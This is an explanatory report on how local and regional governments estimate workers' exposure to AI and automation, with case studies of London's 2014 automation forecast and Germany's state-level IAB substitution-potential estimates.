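# How Regional and City Governments Plan for Economic Disruption from AI

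## How local governments plan for technological change, and how job exposure is estimated

Local and regional governments plan for technological change by estimating which local jobs a new technology could alter and deciding in advance what to do if those jobs decline, change or multiply. In the 2010s these plans dealt with automation in general, including robots, self-service machines and office software. Since about 2025 most have dealt with generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT or Claude that produce text, code and images. Nearly all of the plans start from a count of local jobs and a judgement about what machines can do.

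Local plans for AI are mostly plans for absorbing changes that other people make. A city runs or buys job training, but it does not control how fast AI improves, whether a bank with headquarters elsewhere installs it, or, in most countries, the law on dismissal and redundancy pay. It also pays for much of its services from a local tax base that rises and falls with local wages, shops and offices. American states have more powers, since they run unemployment insurance and can pass some employment law, but they too have to find the money in their own budgets.

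### Forecasts, scenarios and early-warning systems

A forecast is a prediction with a number and a date, such as that a city will probably lose a tenth of its clerical jobs within ten years. Forecasts suit decisions that cannot wait and are costly to reverse, such as whether to build a new training college, and budget offices need them to estimate revenue before planning next year's spending. But job forecasts have a poor record. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, noted that a prominent estimate had marked about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, yet most of those jobs still had healthy growth a decade later. It also noted that the US government's occupational forecasts had usually got the direction right but had added little beyond extending past trends in a straight line.

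A scenario is one internally consistent account of how the future might go. A government writes several, without having to believe any of them, and tests the same plan against each. For example, it might check whether its rainy-day fund (money saved in good years for bad ones) would last through three years of falling professional wages. Scenarios can help a government decide how much to hold in reserve and in what order it would cut spending or borrow. In *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue for scenarios with triggers fixed in advance, because such a plan holds up better under a wrong forecast than one tied to a single number.

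An early-warning system regularly monitors data chosen to show disruption before the headline unemployment rate does, such as job adverts, benefit claims and layoff notices. Governments can use it to decide when to release money or open a retraining programme. Using the monthly US household survey, Anthropic estimated that it could detect a rise of roughly one percentage point in unemployment among the most exposed workers, relative to the least exposed. A city's sample in that survey is far smaller, so a shock there would probably have to be larger to be detected. The choice of data also affects what the system detects. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but it did find a 14 percent drop, only just statistically significant, in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations. Unemployment figures for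 an occupation may miss people who never get a first job, because they have no previous occupation to report.

### From tasks to a figure for a city

All of these tools can draw on an estimate of exposure, the degree to which a technology could do, or speed up, the tasks in a job. Exposure differs from displacement, where workers lose their jobs to a technology or a new way of working, and from augmentation, where a technology helps workers do more or better work without replacing them. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) also separates exposure from adoption, since a task can be exposed in a workplace that has never used AI.

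To estimate job exposure, analysts first split occupations into tasks. Most researchers use O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The version that Mouchel and colleagues used contains 18,796 occupation-task pairs covering 923 occupations.

The analyst then scores how exposed each task is to the technology. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, an OpenAI-led team, set the usual rule in 2023. A task is exposed if a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. The task scores 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if the model would need additional software built around it, and 0 otherwise.

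Each occupation's score is then a weighted average of its task scores, π₁β₁ + π₂β₂ + …, where β is a task's score and π is its share of working time. For example, a hypothetical clerk might spend 55 percent of the week on letters, data entry and summaries (score 1), 10 percent on a claims system that a chatbot cannot access without new software (0.5), and 35 percent at a public counter (0). The clerk's score would be 0.55 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.6.

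Only the last step of the estimate uses local data. The analyst multiplies each occupation's score by the number of people who do that job in the area, adds up the results and divides by the area's total number of jobs. *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, does this for American counties and metropolitan areas. It starts with scores for 858 occupations and matches 738 official occupation codes to the employment statistics, averaging scores where the statistics combine several occupations. A bookkeeper gets the same score everywhere under this method, so cities' results differ only because their mixes of occupations differ.

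### Where the scores come from

Most exposure scores depend on judgements about what a technology can do. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes how Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had machine-learning experts label a sample of occupations as automatable or not, then trained a program to label the rest. Eloundou's team had both people and GPT-4 judge tasks. The International Labour Organization has workers rate tasks and experts check the ratings, then uses two language models to extend them to the rest of about 30,000 tasks.

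Exposure scores produced by language models depend heavily on which model does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and identical tasks to three newer models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of that study, puts the range at 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. The researchers also used the scores to estimate effects in American counties, and the result ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant, depending on which model had rated the tasks.

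Still newer models agree more closely with each other. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which uses a different rubric that first screens out physical tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 gave average task scores of 29, 30 and 34 out of 100. All three sets of scores correlated above 0.9 with the 2023 scores, but the correlation dropped to about 0.4 among tasks that passed the physical screen. Both the old and new scores rank roofers as less exposed than accountants, but they are much less consistent in how they rank office jobs, which is what a financial centre most needs to know.

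Job exposure can also be estimated from patents instead of opinion. Michael Webb's 2020 method, as described by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, identified AI patents by keyword, took verb–noun pairs such as "diagnose" and "disease" from their titles, and measured how far the same pairs appeared in each occupation's task list. Anyone can trace why a job scored high, but two words carry little context, and a keyword search misses some relevant inventions. Planners also cannot assume that any two methods will agree. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.848 between the 2023 scores and an older index based on expert ratings of AI progress, but both rely on judgement. Morgan Frank and colleagues, whose 2025 work Lund and colleagues summarise, compared a decade of scores of many kinds and found them weakly correlated and sometimes opposed.

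The newest estimates of job exposure are based on observed use of AI. Anthropic counts a task as covered if the 2023 scores rate it feasible and enough work-related traffic on Claude involves it. Automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works alongside the model gets half. On the 2023 scores, language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, while Anthropic's measure put coverage at 33 percent. Part of the gap is due to slow adoption, and part arises because Anthropic sees only its own customers, so its data miss a law firm that uses a specialist legal product. Mouchel and colleagues point out that, because the 2023 scores act as a filter, a task that scored 0 then cannot count now, however often people use Claude for it. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) treats capability and use as complements,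 which seems right for a city because capability scores show where change could come and usage scores show where it has started.

### A worked example

The following city is invented. It has 100,000 workers in three groups.

| Group | Workers | Score | Workers × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 20,000 | 0.6 | 12,000 |
| Professionals | 30,000 | 0.4 | 12,000 |
| Care, building and transport workers | 50,000 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
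| Whole city | 100,000 | 0.29 | 29,000 |

The average is 29,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.29. That number is hard for a council or a newspaper to interpret, so the headline figure is usually the share of workers who are "exposed", which requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the clerks count, and 20 percent of workers are exposed. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 adds the professionals and raises the share to 50 percent, with no change in the city or the technology.

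Published estimates also depend on the cut-off and on assumptions about software. *Beyond automation* (2024), a chapter on regional labour markets from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that over 70 percent of workers in member countries have more than 20 percent of their tasks exposed to generative AI, and almost 40 percent have more than half exposed. Both figures assume that firms connect generative AI to other software. Without that assumption, only about a quarter of workers pass the 20 percent cut-off.

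Analysts also have to choose how much credit to give to software that does not exist yet. If the invented professionals spend a tenth of their time on tasks that score 1 and six-tenths on tasks that would need extra software, their score is 0.1 with no credit, 0.4 with half credit and 0.7 with full credit. Full credit takes them over the higher cut-off and lifts the city's exposed share from 20 to 50 percent. Mouchel and colleagues ran this test on the 2023 scores with a cut-off of 0.5, and found 5.5 million exposed American workers with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. In their view no data can settle which is correct, because the question is how much unrealised potential ought to count today.

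A finance department might prefer to weight workers by pay rather than count them equally, because receipts from taxes on income and spending depend on pay. If the hypothetical professionals earn 80,000 a year and everyone else earns 30,000, exposed workers receive 13 percent of the city's payroll at the higher cut-off and 67 percent at the lower, though they make up 20 and 50 percent of its workforce. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* uses payroll weights to score firms, and a city with wage data by occupation could use similar weights.

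### From exposure to job loss

Several things have to happen before a high exposure score leads to a redundancy, including the firm adopting the technology. Dwan-O'Reilly (2026), in *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, a working paper for London's city government, lists some of the obstacles to adoption: staff who distrust the output, liability and data-protection rules, and the cost of redesigning workflows.

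The firm then has to redesign the job, and the result depends largely on whether the exposed tasks can easily be separated from the rest. If they can, the human part of the job shrinks, but if shared context, judgement or accountability ties the tasks together, AI speeds up part of the job and the worker stays.

Employment also depends on demand for the product. If the clerks' output per hour rises by a quarter, the same volume of work needs a fifth fewer hours. If lower prices or better service also bring in a quarter more business, the hours stay the same. Bank tellers are the classic example. According to the OECD, cash machines cut the number of tellers per branch, but branches became cheaper to run, banks opened 43 percent more of them in urban areas, and the tellers' work moved towards sales. Tellers still shrank as a share of American employment. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues name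 new tasks as another influence, since a technology can create occupations that nobody had listed.

The same exposure score can mean augmentation in one place and displacement in another. A clerk with a score of 0.6 at a growing insurer may handle more claims with the help of AI, while a clerk with the same score in a shrinking back office may leave and not be replaced. Displacement often happens this second way. Dwan-O'Reilly expects it to appear partly as slower recruitment and unfilled vacancies, which a count of layoffs would miss.

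How much displacement harms workers depends on whether they can find new jobs. A worker's adaptive capacity is how well they could move to other work if their job changed, judged by their savings, skills, age and local openings. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) builds an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations that cover 95.9 percent of the US workforce. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity, and 6.1 million combined high exposure with low capacity. The 6.1 million figure is more useful for allocating a training budget. Nearby openings do not guarantee that displaced workers find jobs. In regions where automation had displaced workers over the previous decade, the OECD found that new jobs outnumbered lost ones, but it could not be sure that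 the displaced workers got them.

### Three tests of a local estimate

Job exposure scores are often older than the reports that use them. In 2026 researchers still used the 2023 scores, which describe what GPT-4 could do. Lund and colleagues put the best models of mid-2026 about 26 percent above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but the index has no natural zero, so the percentage shows little more than the direction of change. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on paid freelance projects, is easier to interpret. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects acceptably. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

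Newer exposure scores are not necessarily higher. Mouchel and colleagues, whose raters considered the AI systems of 2026, got a lower average than the 2023 scores because the raters gave less credit to hypothetical software. The overall ranking of occupations barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.91), but the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Older scores may still rank broad groups tolerably well, but they are a poor guide to the size of the exposed group or to exposure in a town that depends on legal services.

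Estimating a city's job exposure requires recent local counts by occupation, from a sample large enough to support that detail. For London, Dwan-O'Reilly pooled three years of a national survey. Industry figures are a poor substitute, since a bank's head office and its call centre belong to the same industry. It should also be clear whether the counts cover people who work in the city or people who live there, because office taxes depend on the first group and demand for local services depends mostly on the second. Even with good counts, the estimate will be imprecise, because O\*NET describes American workplaces, translating its occupations into another country's job categories introduces errors, and a single score per occupation does not distinguish a trainee from a partner.

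A credible study separates exposure from job loss. It gives the exposure figure, then separately lists its assumptions about how many firms will adopt AI, how demand will respond, and over how many years. Multiplying the exposed share by the workforce and calling the result "jobs at risk" leaves out these assumptions.

There is still little evidence on which to base those assumptions. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study of payroll records in which employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations. Frank and colleagues found that no single exposure score predicts unemployment risk well, but that a combination of five explains about 30 percent of the variation between occupations. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* argues that nobody can know whether current scores are right because there is nothing to check them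 against, which slightly overstates the problem given these findings. On this evidence, a city with 20,000 exposed clerks has good reason to watch clerical hiring and pay for some retraining, but it can't yet justify budgeting for a specific number of lost jobs.

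## London's 2014 automation forecast and what happened afterwards

In November 2014, well before generative AI, the consultancy Deloitte estimated in *Agiletown* that 30 percent of London's jobs, and 35 percent of jobs across the UK, were at high risk of automation over the next two decades. It put 51 percent of London's jobs at low risk, the highest share in any UK region. Deloitte worked with two Oxford academics, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, who had published a similar estimate for the United States a year earlier. More than half of the forecast period, which runs to 2034, has passed.

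The risk fell mainly on low-paid work. Knowles-Cutler (2015), who was Deloitte's partner for London, wrote in *Computers, robots and tripod martians* that 63 percent of the London jobs paying £30,000 or less were at high risk. They were over eight times more likely to be lost to automation than jobs paying more than £100,000. By that ratio, fewer than 8 percent of the best-paid jobs were at high risk. Across the UK, low-paid jobs were nearly five times more likely to be lost.

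Deloitte expected London to gain more jobs than it lost, and 73 percent of the 100 London businesses it surveyed planned to hire over the following five years. But Knowles-Cutler described the 30 percent as jobs "at high risk of disappearing", and the trade magazine Construction Management used the same words for the UK figure. Readers could easily mistake an estimate of what machines might do for a forecast of redundancies.

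### How Frey and Osborne scored occupations

Frey and Osborne's machine-learning experts met in Oxford in early 2013 and worked from O\*NET task descriptions for 70 occupations. They judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the whole job, assuming the necessary data existed. They gave 37 occupations a 1 for yes, including cashiers, sewing machine operators and accountants, and the rest a 0 for no, including dentists, plumbers and judges.

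Frey and Osborne then chose nine O\*NET ratings for the abilities and conditions that they expected to hinder automation. Three concerned handling objects (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two creativity (originality and fine arts), and four dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). They fitted a Gaussian process classifier to the 70 labelled occupations. This statistical model gives similar probabilities to occupations with similar ratings, so they could extend the experts' answers to all 702 occupations for which they had data.

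The headline figure was that 47 percent of American workers were in high-risk occupations, defined as those with a probability of automation of 0.7 or higher. Deloitte applied the approach to 369 types of job in the UK. The method did not assume a gap in risk between low-paid and high-paid jobs, because pay was not one of the nine ratings. However, well-paid jobs more often require originality and negotiation, which were among the ratings.

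The model's results sometimes differed from the experts' labels. The experts had marked waiters as safe, but the model gave waiters a high probability of automation because their ratings resembled those of jobs marked automatable. *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) counts this as a success because a restaurant chain without waiters opened in 2016. One chain shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but it is weak evidence about the whole occupation.

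In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019), two economists at the University of Melbourne, found problems at every stage of Frey and Osborne's method. The share of US workers counted as at high risk was 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 percent with a cut-off of 0.9. They could find no account of how Frey and Osborne had combined the experts' opinions. They argued that telling the experts to assume that data existed left out a large part of many jobs, because gathering information is of at least average importance in 12 of the 13 professional occupations that the experts marked as automatable. They also found that, across the full list, jobs that needed more dexterity were rated as more at risk, which contradicts Frey and Osborne's theory that the need for dexterity makes a job harder to automate.

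One of Coelli and Borland's objections has held up poorly. They could not see how anyone had agreed to label accountants as automatable, because interpreting a company's records seemed beyond AI. Exposure scores designed for language models now rate accountants as more exposed than roofers.

### How the figure reached London's planners

The Oxford scores soon reached a large audience. In 2015 the BBC used them for an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?". The tool had 1.3 million views on its first day, according to *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects of automation*, the University of Oxford's submission on the research's influence. The Taylor Review of working practices, which the prime minister commissioned, also cited the research. In December 2016 London's *Evening Standard* told its readers that robots were coming for their jobs.

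The think tank Centre for London published its own estimate in 2018, with support from the consultancy EY. In *Human Capital*, Kulka and Brown (2018) matched the American occupation codes to British ones and applied the 2013 scores to London's workforce. They found that 33 percent of jobs had high potential for automation, 19 percent medium and 48 percent low. They used "potential" instead of "probability" because wages, regulation and employers' preferences would also affect whether a firm automated a job. Their 33 percent does little to confirm Deloitte's 30 percent, because both estimates come from the same Oxford research and were unlikely to differ much.

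The Centre for London report gave more useful local detail. It identified retail and wholesale, transport and storage, and hotels and food as the sectors most likely to be affected, which together had about a million London jobs. It also argued that Brexit and a rising minimum wage could lead industries that relied on low-paid European workers to automate sooner. Its recommendations would have been just as reasonable if the estimate had been 15 percent: teaching people how to learn as well as preparing them for qualifications, an immigration policy that kept skilled workers in the city, and regulation that let firms try new technology.

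Meanwhile, City Hall's *London labour market projections 2017* (GLA Economics, 2017) extended the past relationship between output and jobs to project 6.9 million jobs in London by 2041. This included strong growth in hotels and food, which Centre for London would soon place among the most automatable sectors. Automation could affect such a projection only after it had changed the productivity figures. A planner with both documents knew which sectors automation might change and how many jobs past trends implied, but had no way to combine the two.

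By the time of the Covid pandemic, London had taken over responsibility for adult education, and the OECD studied what its adults would need to learn. *Preparing London for the impact of automation and technological change* estimated that 8 percent of London jobs in 2018 were highly automatable and that automation would probably change another 21 percent significantly, a total of 29 percent. The UK figures were 11.7 and 26 percent, and no region had lower figures than London. The OECD found that young people and immigrants faced the most risk. Its figures for these groups are hard to reconcile with the 29 percent total because they put all adults at 39 percent, but the order of the groups matters more for deciding whom to train.

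### Why the OECD found so few high-risk jobs

Deloitte's 30 percent and the OECD's 29 percent are close only by coincidence, because Deloitte's figure covers high-risk jobs alone. The OECD's figure for high-risk jobs is 8 percent. The other 21 percentage points are jobs with a probability of automation between 50 and 70 percent.

The two estimates differ because Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, as if everyone with the same job title did the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, objected that even high-risk occupations often include many tasks that are hard to automate. They used an international survey in which workers report what they do, and found only 9 percent of American jobs at risk. The OECD later used the same survey with a different model and got an average of 14 percent across 32 countries.

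A made-up example shows how this lowers the count. Suppose 1,000 secretaries share an occupation score of 0.72, so all of them are above the 0.7 line for high risk. A survey then finds that 300 of them mostly type and file, and score 0.9, while 700 also plan events and negotiate with suppliers, and score 0.64. The average is still 0.72, but only 300 are now high-risk. An occupation just under the line may also include some workers who are over it, so the total falls only if more workers drop below the line than rise above it. That was likely with Frey and Osborne's scores because so many occupations were above 0.7.

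Osborne and Frey doubt that this explains most of the gap. They say truck drivers' tasks do not vary that much, and that firms simplify work to automate it, much as farms with different soils all adopted tractors. They also object that Arntz and colleagues' model used personal characteristics such as sex, education and income, so it would put a taxi driver with a doctorate at lower risk of automation than one without.

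Coelli and Borland agree with them here, although they reject most of the original study. The survey sorts workers into only 39 broad groups, which blurs the differences between occupations and pulls the scores towards the middle. That fits the OECD's results, in which the median job had a 48 percent chance of automation. The 8 percent figure for London is therefore partly due to coarse data and should not be treated as a correction of Deloitte's 30 percent.

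Both methods also use the same 70 labels. The OECD converted them to international job codes and trained its model on them, so all three London estimates depend on one group of experts' judgments from 2013.

### London jobs after 2014

The number of jobs in London rose by 217,000 between 2014 and 2016, to 5.68 million, according to GLA Economics. The employment rate among Londoners reached a record of almost 74 percent by the spring of 2017 (Bell, 2017, *No more robot wars in London*). Deloitte had expected employment to grow even as some jobs disappeared, so these figures do not refute its forecast. Productivity, however, grew slowly. GLA Economics noted that employment had risen much faster than output would suggest, and the OECD found that GDP per worker in London was only 2 percent higher in 2018 than in 2008. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker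 would probably have risen faster.

Deloitte's London figures for individual high-risk occupations cover 2001 to 2014. Over those years the city lost 44 percent of its secretaries and executive assistants, 48 percent of its counter clerks, 56 percent of its travel agents, 58 percent of its filing clerks and 65 percent of its librarians. These losses were all in the direction the scores implied, but they came before the forecast, so they show only that the scores fitted an existing trend.

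The London evidence for the years after the forecast covers broad groups of jobs. The OECD found that recent job creation had mostly been in occupations and sectors less exposed to automation. It also found that the share of middle-skill jobs had fallen by 9 percentage points since 2000, and that high-skill jobs had replaced most of them. Both findings fit Deloitte's ranking of jobs, though the shift from middle-skill to high-skill jobs began long before 2014.

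Deloitte's *From brawn to brains* (2015) estimated that technology had contributed to the loss of about 800,000 lower-skilled UK jobs over the previous 15 years, or some 53,000 a year. In a later press release, Deloitte put the number of UK jobs at high risk of automation at 11 million. If all of them disappeared within 20 years, the loss would average 550,000 a year, about ten times the earlier rate. Anyone planning for losses on that scale needed a reason to expect such an acceleration.

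The UK employment rate rose every year from 2013 until the pandemic, reaching 76.3 percent, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Adopt, adapt and improve* (2022). Its peaks in the previous four decades had been around 73 percent. An LSE analysis of UK occupations from 2013 to 2019 found "some vindication" for Frey and Osborne in which jobs grew and which did not, although total employment kept growing.

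### Tests in other countries

Larger studies abroad had similar results. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) followed 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. It tested the OECD's own worker-level risk scores, not the Oxford ones. Employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. Clerical support workers, sales workers and printing workers were among the few occupations that shrank. Countries with more high-risk jobs did not have slower employment growth, possibly because automation also raised productivity and demand.

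The scores were much less reliable for individual occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs rated highly automatable, yet theirs was among the fastest-growing occupations. Workers' tenure with their employer fell slightly in the riskier occupations, by about a month over seven years for each additional 10 percentage points of risk.

Coelli and Borland tested the Oxford scores against American employment in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. When they used the full range of probabilities instead of two groups, the difference was statistically significant, with an occupation scored 1 growing 6.6 percentage points less than one scored 0.

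They then sorted occupations by an older rule, based on whether a job is routine and whether it is manual or mental work, and the gap associated with the Oxford scores shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer significant. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by about 1 percent, and the other groups by 11 to 12 percent. The Oxford scores predicted growth mainly because they gave high probabilities to routine office jobs, which economists already knew to be in decline. Some scores were also badly wrong. Personal care aides, for example, were rated high-risk, but their number nearly doubled to more than 2 million.

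In a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel listed 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had used as examples of jobs threatened by robots and AI. Their combined employment grew by 7.5 percent from 2008 to 2018, slightly more than the 6.6 percent for all jobs. The table gives some of his figures.

| Occupation | Change in US jobs, 1999–2009 (%) | Change in US jobs, 2008–18 (%) |
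|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −36.6 | −50.9 |
| Computer programmers | −30.4 | −41.3 |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9 | −20.5 |
| Cashiers | +8.8 | +2.8 |
| Heavy truck drivers | −0.5 | +8.9 |
| Fast food and counter workers | +35.1 | +29.7 |
| Customer service representatives | +22.7 | +32.0 |
| All jobs | +10.5 | +6.6 |

The three occupations that fell most steeply had also been falling in the previous decade, before the modern AI industry existed, so Handel saw no general break with earlier trends. The feared 47 percent fall over 20 years would mean shrinking by roughly a quarter each decade, and he found that only 9 percent of American jobs in 1999 were in occupations that went on to shrink that fast. One weakness of his test is that commentators chose the examples on his list and may have picked vivid ones over typical ones.

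All of these studies end before firms had generative AI. Paralegals, technical writers and credit analysts were on the 2013 list of automatable jobs, and software can do far more of their work in 2026 than it could in 2018. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, extends the test to 2019–24 by comparing the Oxford scores with newer ones based on use of Microsoft's Copilot. It starts from the concern that the old forecasts understated the range of exposed occupations, whereas critics in the 2010s argued that they overstated it.

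### The forecasters' reply

Frey and Osborne wrote in 2018 that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not estimate how fast automation would happen. It estimated which jobs machines could technically do over an unspecified number of years. They compared it to a hypothetical estimate that technology could replace 40 percent of jobs, made in 1900, when over 40 percent of the workforce was in agriculture. That estimate would have been about right, since farming now employs less than 2 percent, but other work replaced those jobs.

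The original paper supports much of this, since it said it was not estimating how many jobs firms would actually automate. But it also suggested a timescale of "perhaps a decade or two" and said that high-probability occupations were likely to give way to computers "relatively soon". Deloitte set the timescale at two decades and later said its report had "forecasted" the 35 percent. The University of Oxford submission credits the research with giving policymakers "quantitative, actionable information", a strong claim for a number with no date or assumption about adoption.

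Some critics also misread the figure. *Oops* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, took the 47 percent to mean jobs that technology would probably eliminate within 20 years, and declared after nine years that this hadn't happened. London's equivalent deadline, 2034, is still eight years away, and adoption could speed up before then. But if the figure only measures what is technically possible, employment statistics can't prove it wrong even then. That also makes it much less useful to a city, which has to plan for what employers will do by a certain year.

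### What London could have done with the number

London could have used the ranking of jobs to direct adult education. Low-paid clerical and sales workers were a reasonable group to help, and the OECD's back-test suggests that the riskier half of occupations offered fewer new openings. But London could have identified these workers without a machine-learning model. Secretarial and filing jobs had been disappearing for over a decade, and the older division into routine and non-routine work predicted employment at least as well as the model did.

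The ranking was too crude to guide decisions about particular courses. A college that closed its catering or care courses because of the scores might have cut training for some of the fastest-growing jobs. The city also could not use the 30 percent figure to estimate redundancies, benefit claims or lost tax revenue in any given year, because it did not account for the rate of adoption or for new jobs.

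Bell, of the Resolution Foundation, argued in 2017 that London's policymakers should worry less about robots and more about insecure work and pay, which had fallen by 13 percent in the city since 2009. That was good advice at a time when pay was falling and jobs were plentiful, but it relied partly on the belief that professional and finance jobs were much less susceptible to automation.

The same belief lay behind Deloitte's estimate that 51 percent of London jobs were at low risk. Frey and Osborne changed their view a decade after their original study, concluding in the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts* that generative AI had widened the scope of automation and that jobs people can do remotely were more likely to be automated. Many of London's supposedly safe jobs are office jobs that can be done remotely, so the low-risk figure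 needed revising more urgently than the headline figure of 30 percent.

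## Germany's repeated estimates of automation potential by state

The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, has estimated four times since 2015 how much of the country's work could already be done by machines. It publishes this measure, called *Substituierbarkeitspotenzial* (substitution potential), for each federal state. IAB's coders reassess the tasks every three years, so the figures show how exposure changed as technology improved, whereas London's estimates from the 2010s all reused one set of expert labels from 2013.

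### How IAB scores an occupation

Substitution potential is the share of an occupation's core tasks that existing computers or computer-controlled machines could do without a person. The tasks come from BERUFENET, a Federal Employment Agency database of about 4,600 occupations and more than 9,000 tasks. Occupational experts choose the core tasks from training regulations and job adverts and update them every year. According to IAB (2024), three coders independently research each task and judge whether an existing machine or program could do all of it. They consider only technical feasibility, so a task can count as replaceable even if the law forbids automating it or a person does it more cheaply.

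*Relevanz der Digitalisierung für die Bundesländer* (Buch, Dengler and Matthes, 2016), IAB's first comparison of the states, uses shop assistants as an example. Machines could do four of their six core tasks (labelling goods, balancing the till, taking payment and packing), which gives an automation potential of 67 percent. Advising customers and selling still need a person.

IAB classes an occupation's automation potential as high when it is above 70 percent, so shop assistants fall just below the threshold. It took this threshold from Frey and Osborne, who applied it to the probability that machines could do the whole job. IAB applies it to the share of tasks that machines could do, so an occupation can be classed as high even when more than a quarter of its tasks still need a person.

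Unlike the Oxford experts, who labelled a sample of whole occupations, IAB's coders rate every task, based on what machines on the market can do now rather than what they might do in two decades. They also avoid errors from translating American occupation codes. But, as in the Oxford study, everyone with the same job title gets the same score. IAB also has no data on how long tasks take, so it gives each core task equal weight, which makes scores volatile for occupations with few core tasks. Shorthand typists have only two, so one changed rating moves their score by 50 points. Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche (2026) also concede in *Strukturwandel in Thüringen*, an IAB report on the state of Thuringia, that a task label such as "packing" can mean different things in a sweet factory and at a port.

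### The national figures

The first edition, *Folgen der Digitalisierung für die Arbeitswelt* (Dengler and Matthes), estimated that about 15 percent of German jobs were in occupations with high automation potential and found hardly any occupation that machines could take over completely. That was close to the 12 percent that Arntz and colleagues had estimated for Germany from workers' own descriptions of their tasks, and far below the half that some readers had inferred from Frey and Osborne. The share has risen in every edition since. It covers only employees who pay social insurance, which leaves out civil servants and the self-employed.

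| Technology of | Published | Jobs with high potential (millions) | Share with high potential (%) | Share with low potential, 30 percent of tasks or less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2015 | 4.4 | 15 | 40 |
| 2016 | 2018 | 7.9 | 25 | 28 |
| 2019 | 2021 | 11.3 | 34 | 25 |
| 2022 | 2024 | 13.0 | 38 | 21 |

Over the same nine years, the total number of these jobs grew 17 percent, from 29.4 million to 34.4 million. Anyone who read the 2013 figure as a forecast of job losses would therefore have been wrong about the direction of employment.

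### Why Saarland ranks high and Berlin low

On the 2013 scores, Berlin had the lowest share of jobs with high automation potential, at 8.1 percent. Saarland, a small industrial state on the French border, had the highest, at 20.4 percent, followed by Thuringia at 18.8 percent and Baden-Württemberg at 17.4 percent.

The ranking mostly reflects how large a share of each state's jobs are in factory work. IAB's coders found in 2013 that machines could do 73 percent of the core tasks in production occupations and 64 percent in technical manufacturing occupations. The share was 22 percent in health and 7 percent in social and cultural work, which includes childcare and teaching. The two factory groups made up about 10 percent of jobs in Berlin and about 25 percent in Saarland.

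Manufacturing accounts for roughly 13 of the 15 percentage points between Saarland and Berlin in the share of workers with high-potential jobs, based on figures in *Digitalisierung in den Bundesländern* (Dengler, Matthes and Wydra-Somaggio, 2018). In 2016 manufacturing employed 25.6 percent of Saarland's workers, and 63.9 percent of them had high-potential jobs. In Berlin the figures were 7.7 percent and 44.7 percent. Multiplying each pair shows that manufacturing supplied about 16 of Saarland's 30.0 percentage points and about 3 of Berlin's 14.6.

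A state's score depends on what its manufacturing workers do as well as how many it has. Bavaria had nearly as large a share of manufacturing workers as Saarland but scored only slightly above the national average, since more of its workers did research, development and production planning. IAB-Forum, the institute's online magazine, gives a similar explanation for Baden-Württemberg, where many technical manufacturing workers design products or control production. Service jobs also differ between states. Bremen, Hamburg and Berlin all have many workers in a group of business services that includes temp agencies, cleaning and security. In Bremen these are largely unskilled warehouse workers, whose tasks machines can mostly do, while cleaners, guards and call-centre staff make up a larger share in the other two cities.

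The order of the states hardly changed in later editions. On the 2016 scores, Saxony fell from just above the national average to just below it, and Bremen moved the other way. IAB's *Hohes Substituierbarkeitspotenzial in den Bundesländern 2019* (2021) still ranks Saarland highest at 38.6 percent, followed by Thuringia at 37.2 and Baden-Württemberg at 36.8. Berlin was still lowest at 22.6 percent, below Mecklenburg-Vorpommern (27.1) and Hamburg (28.3).

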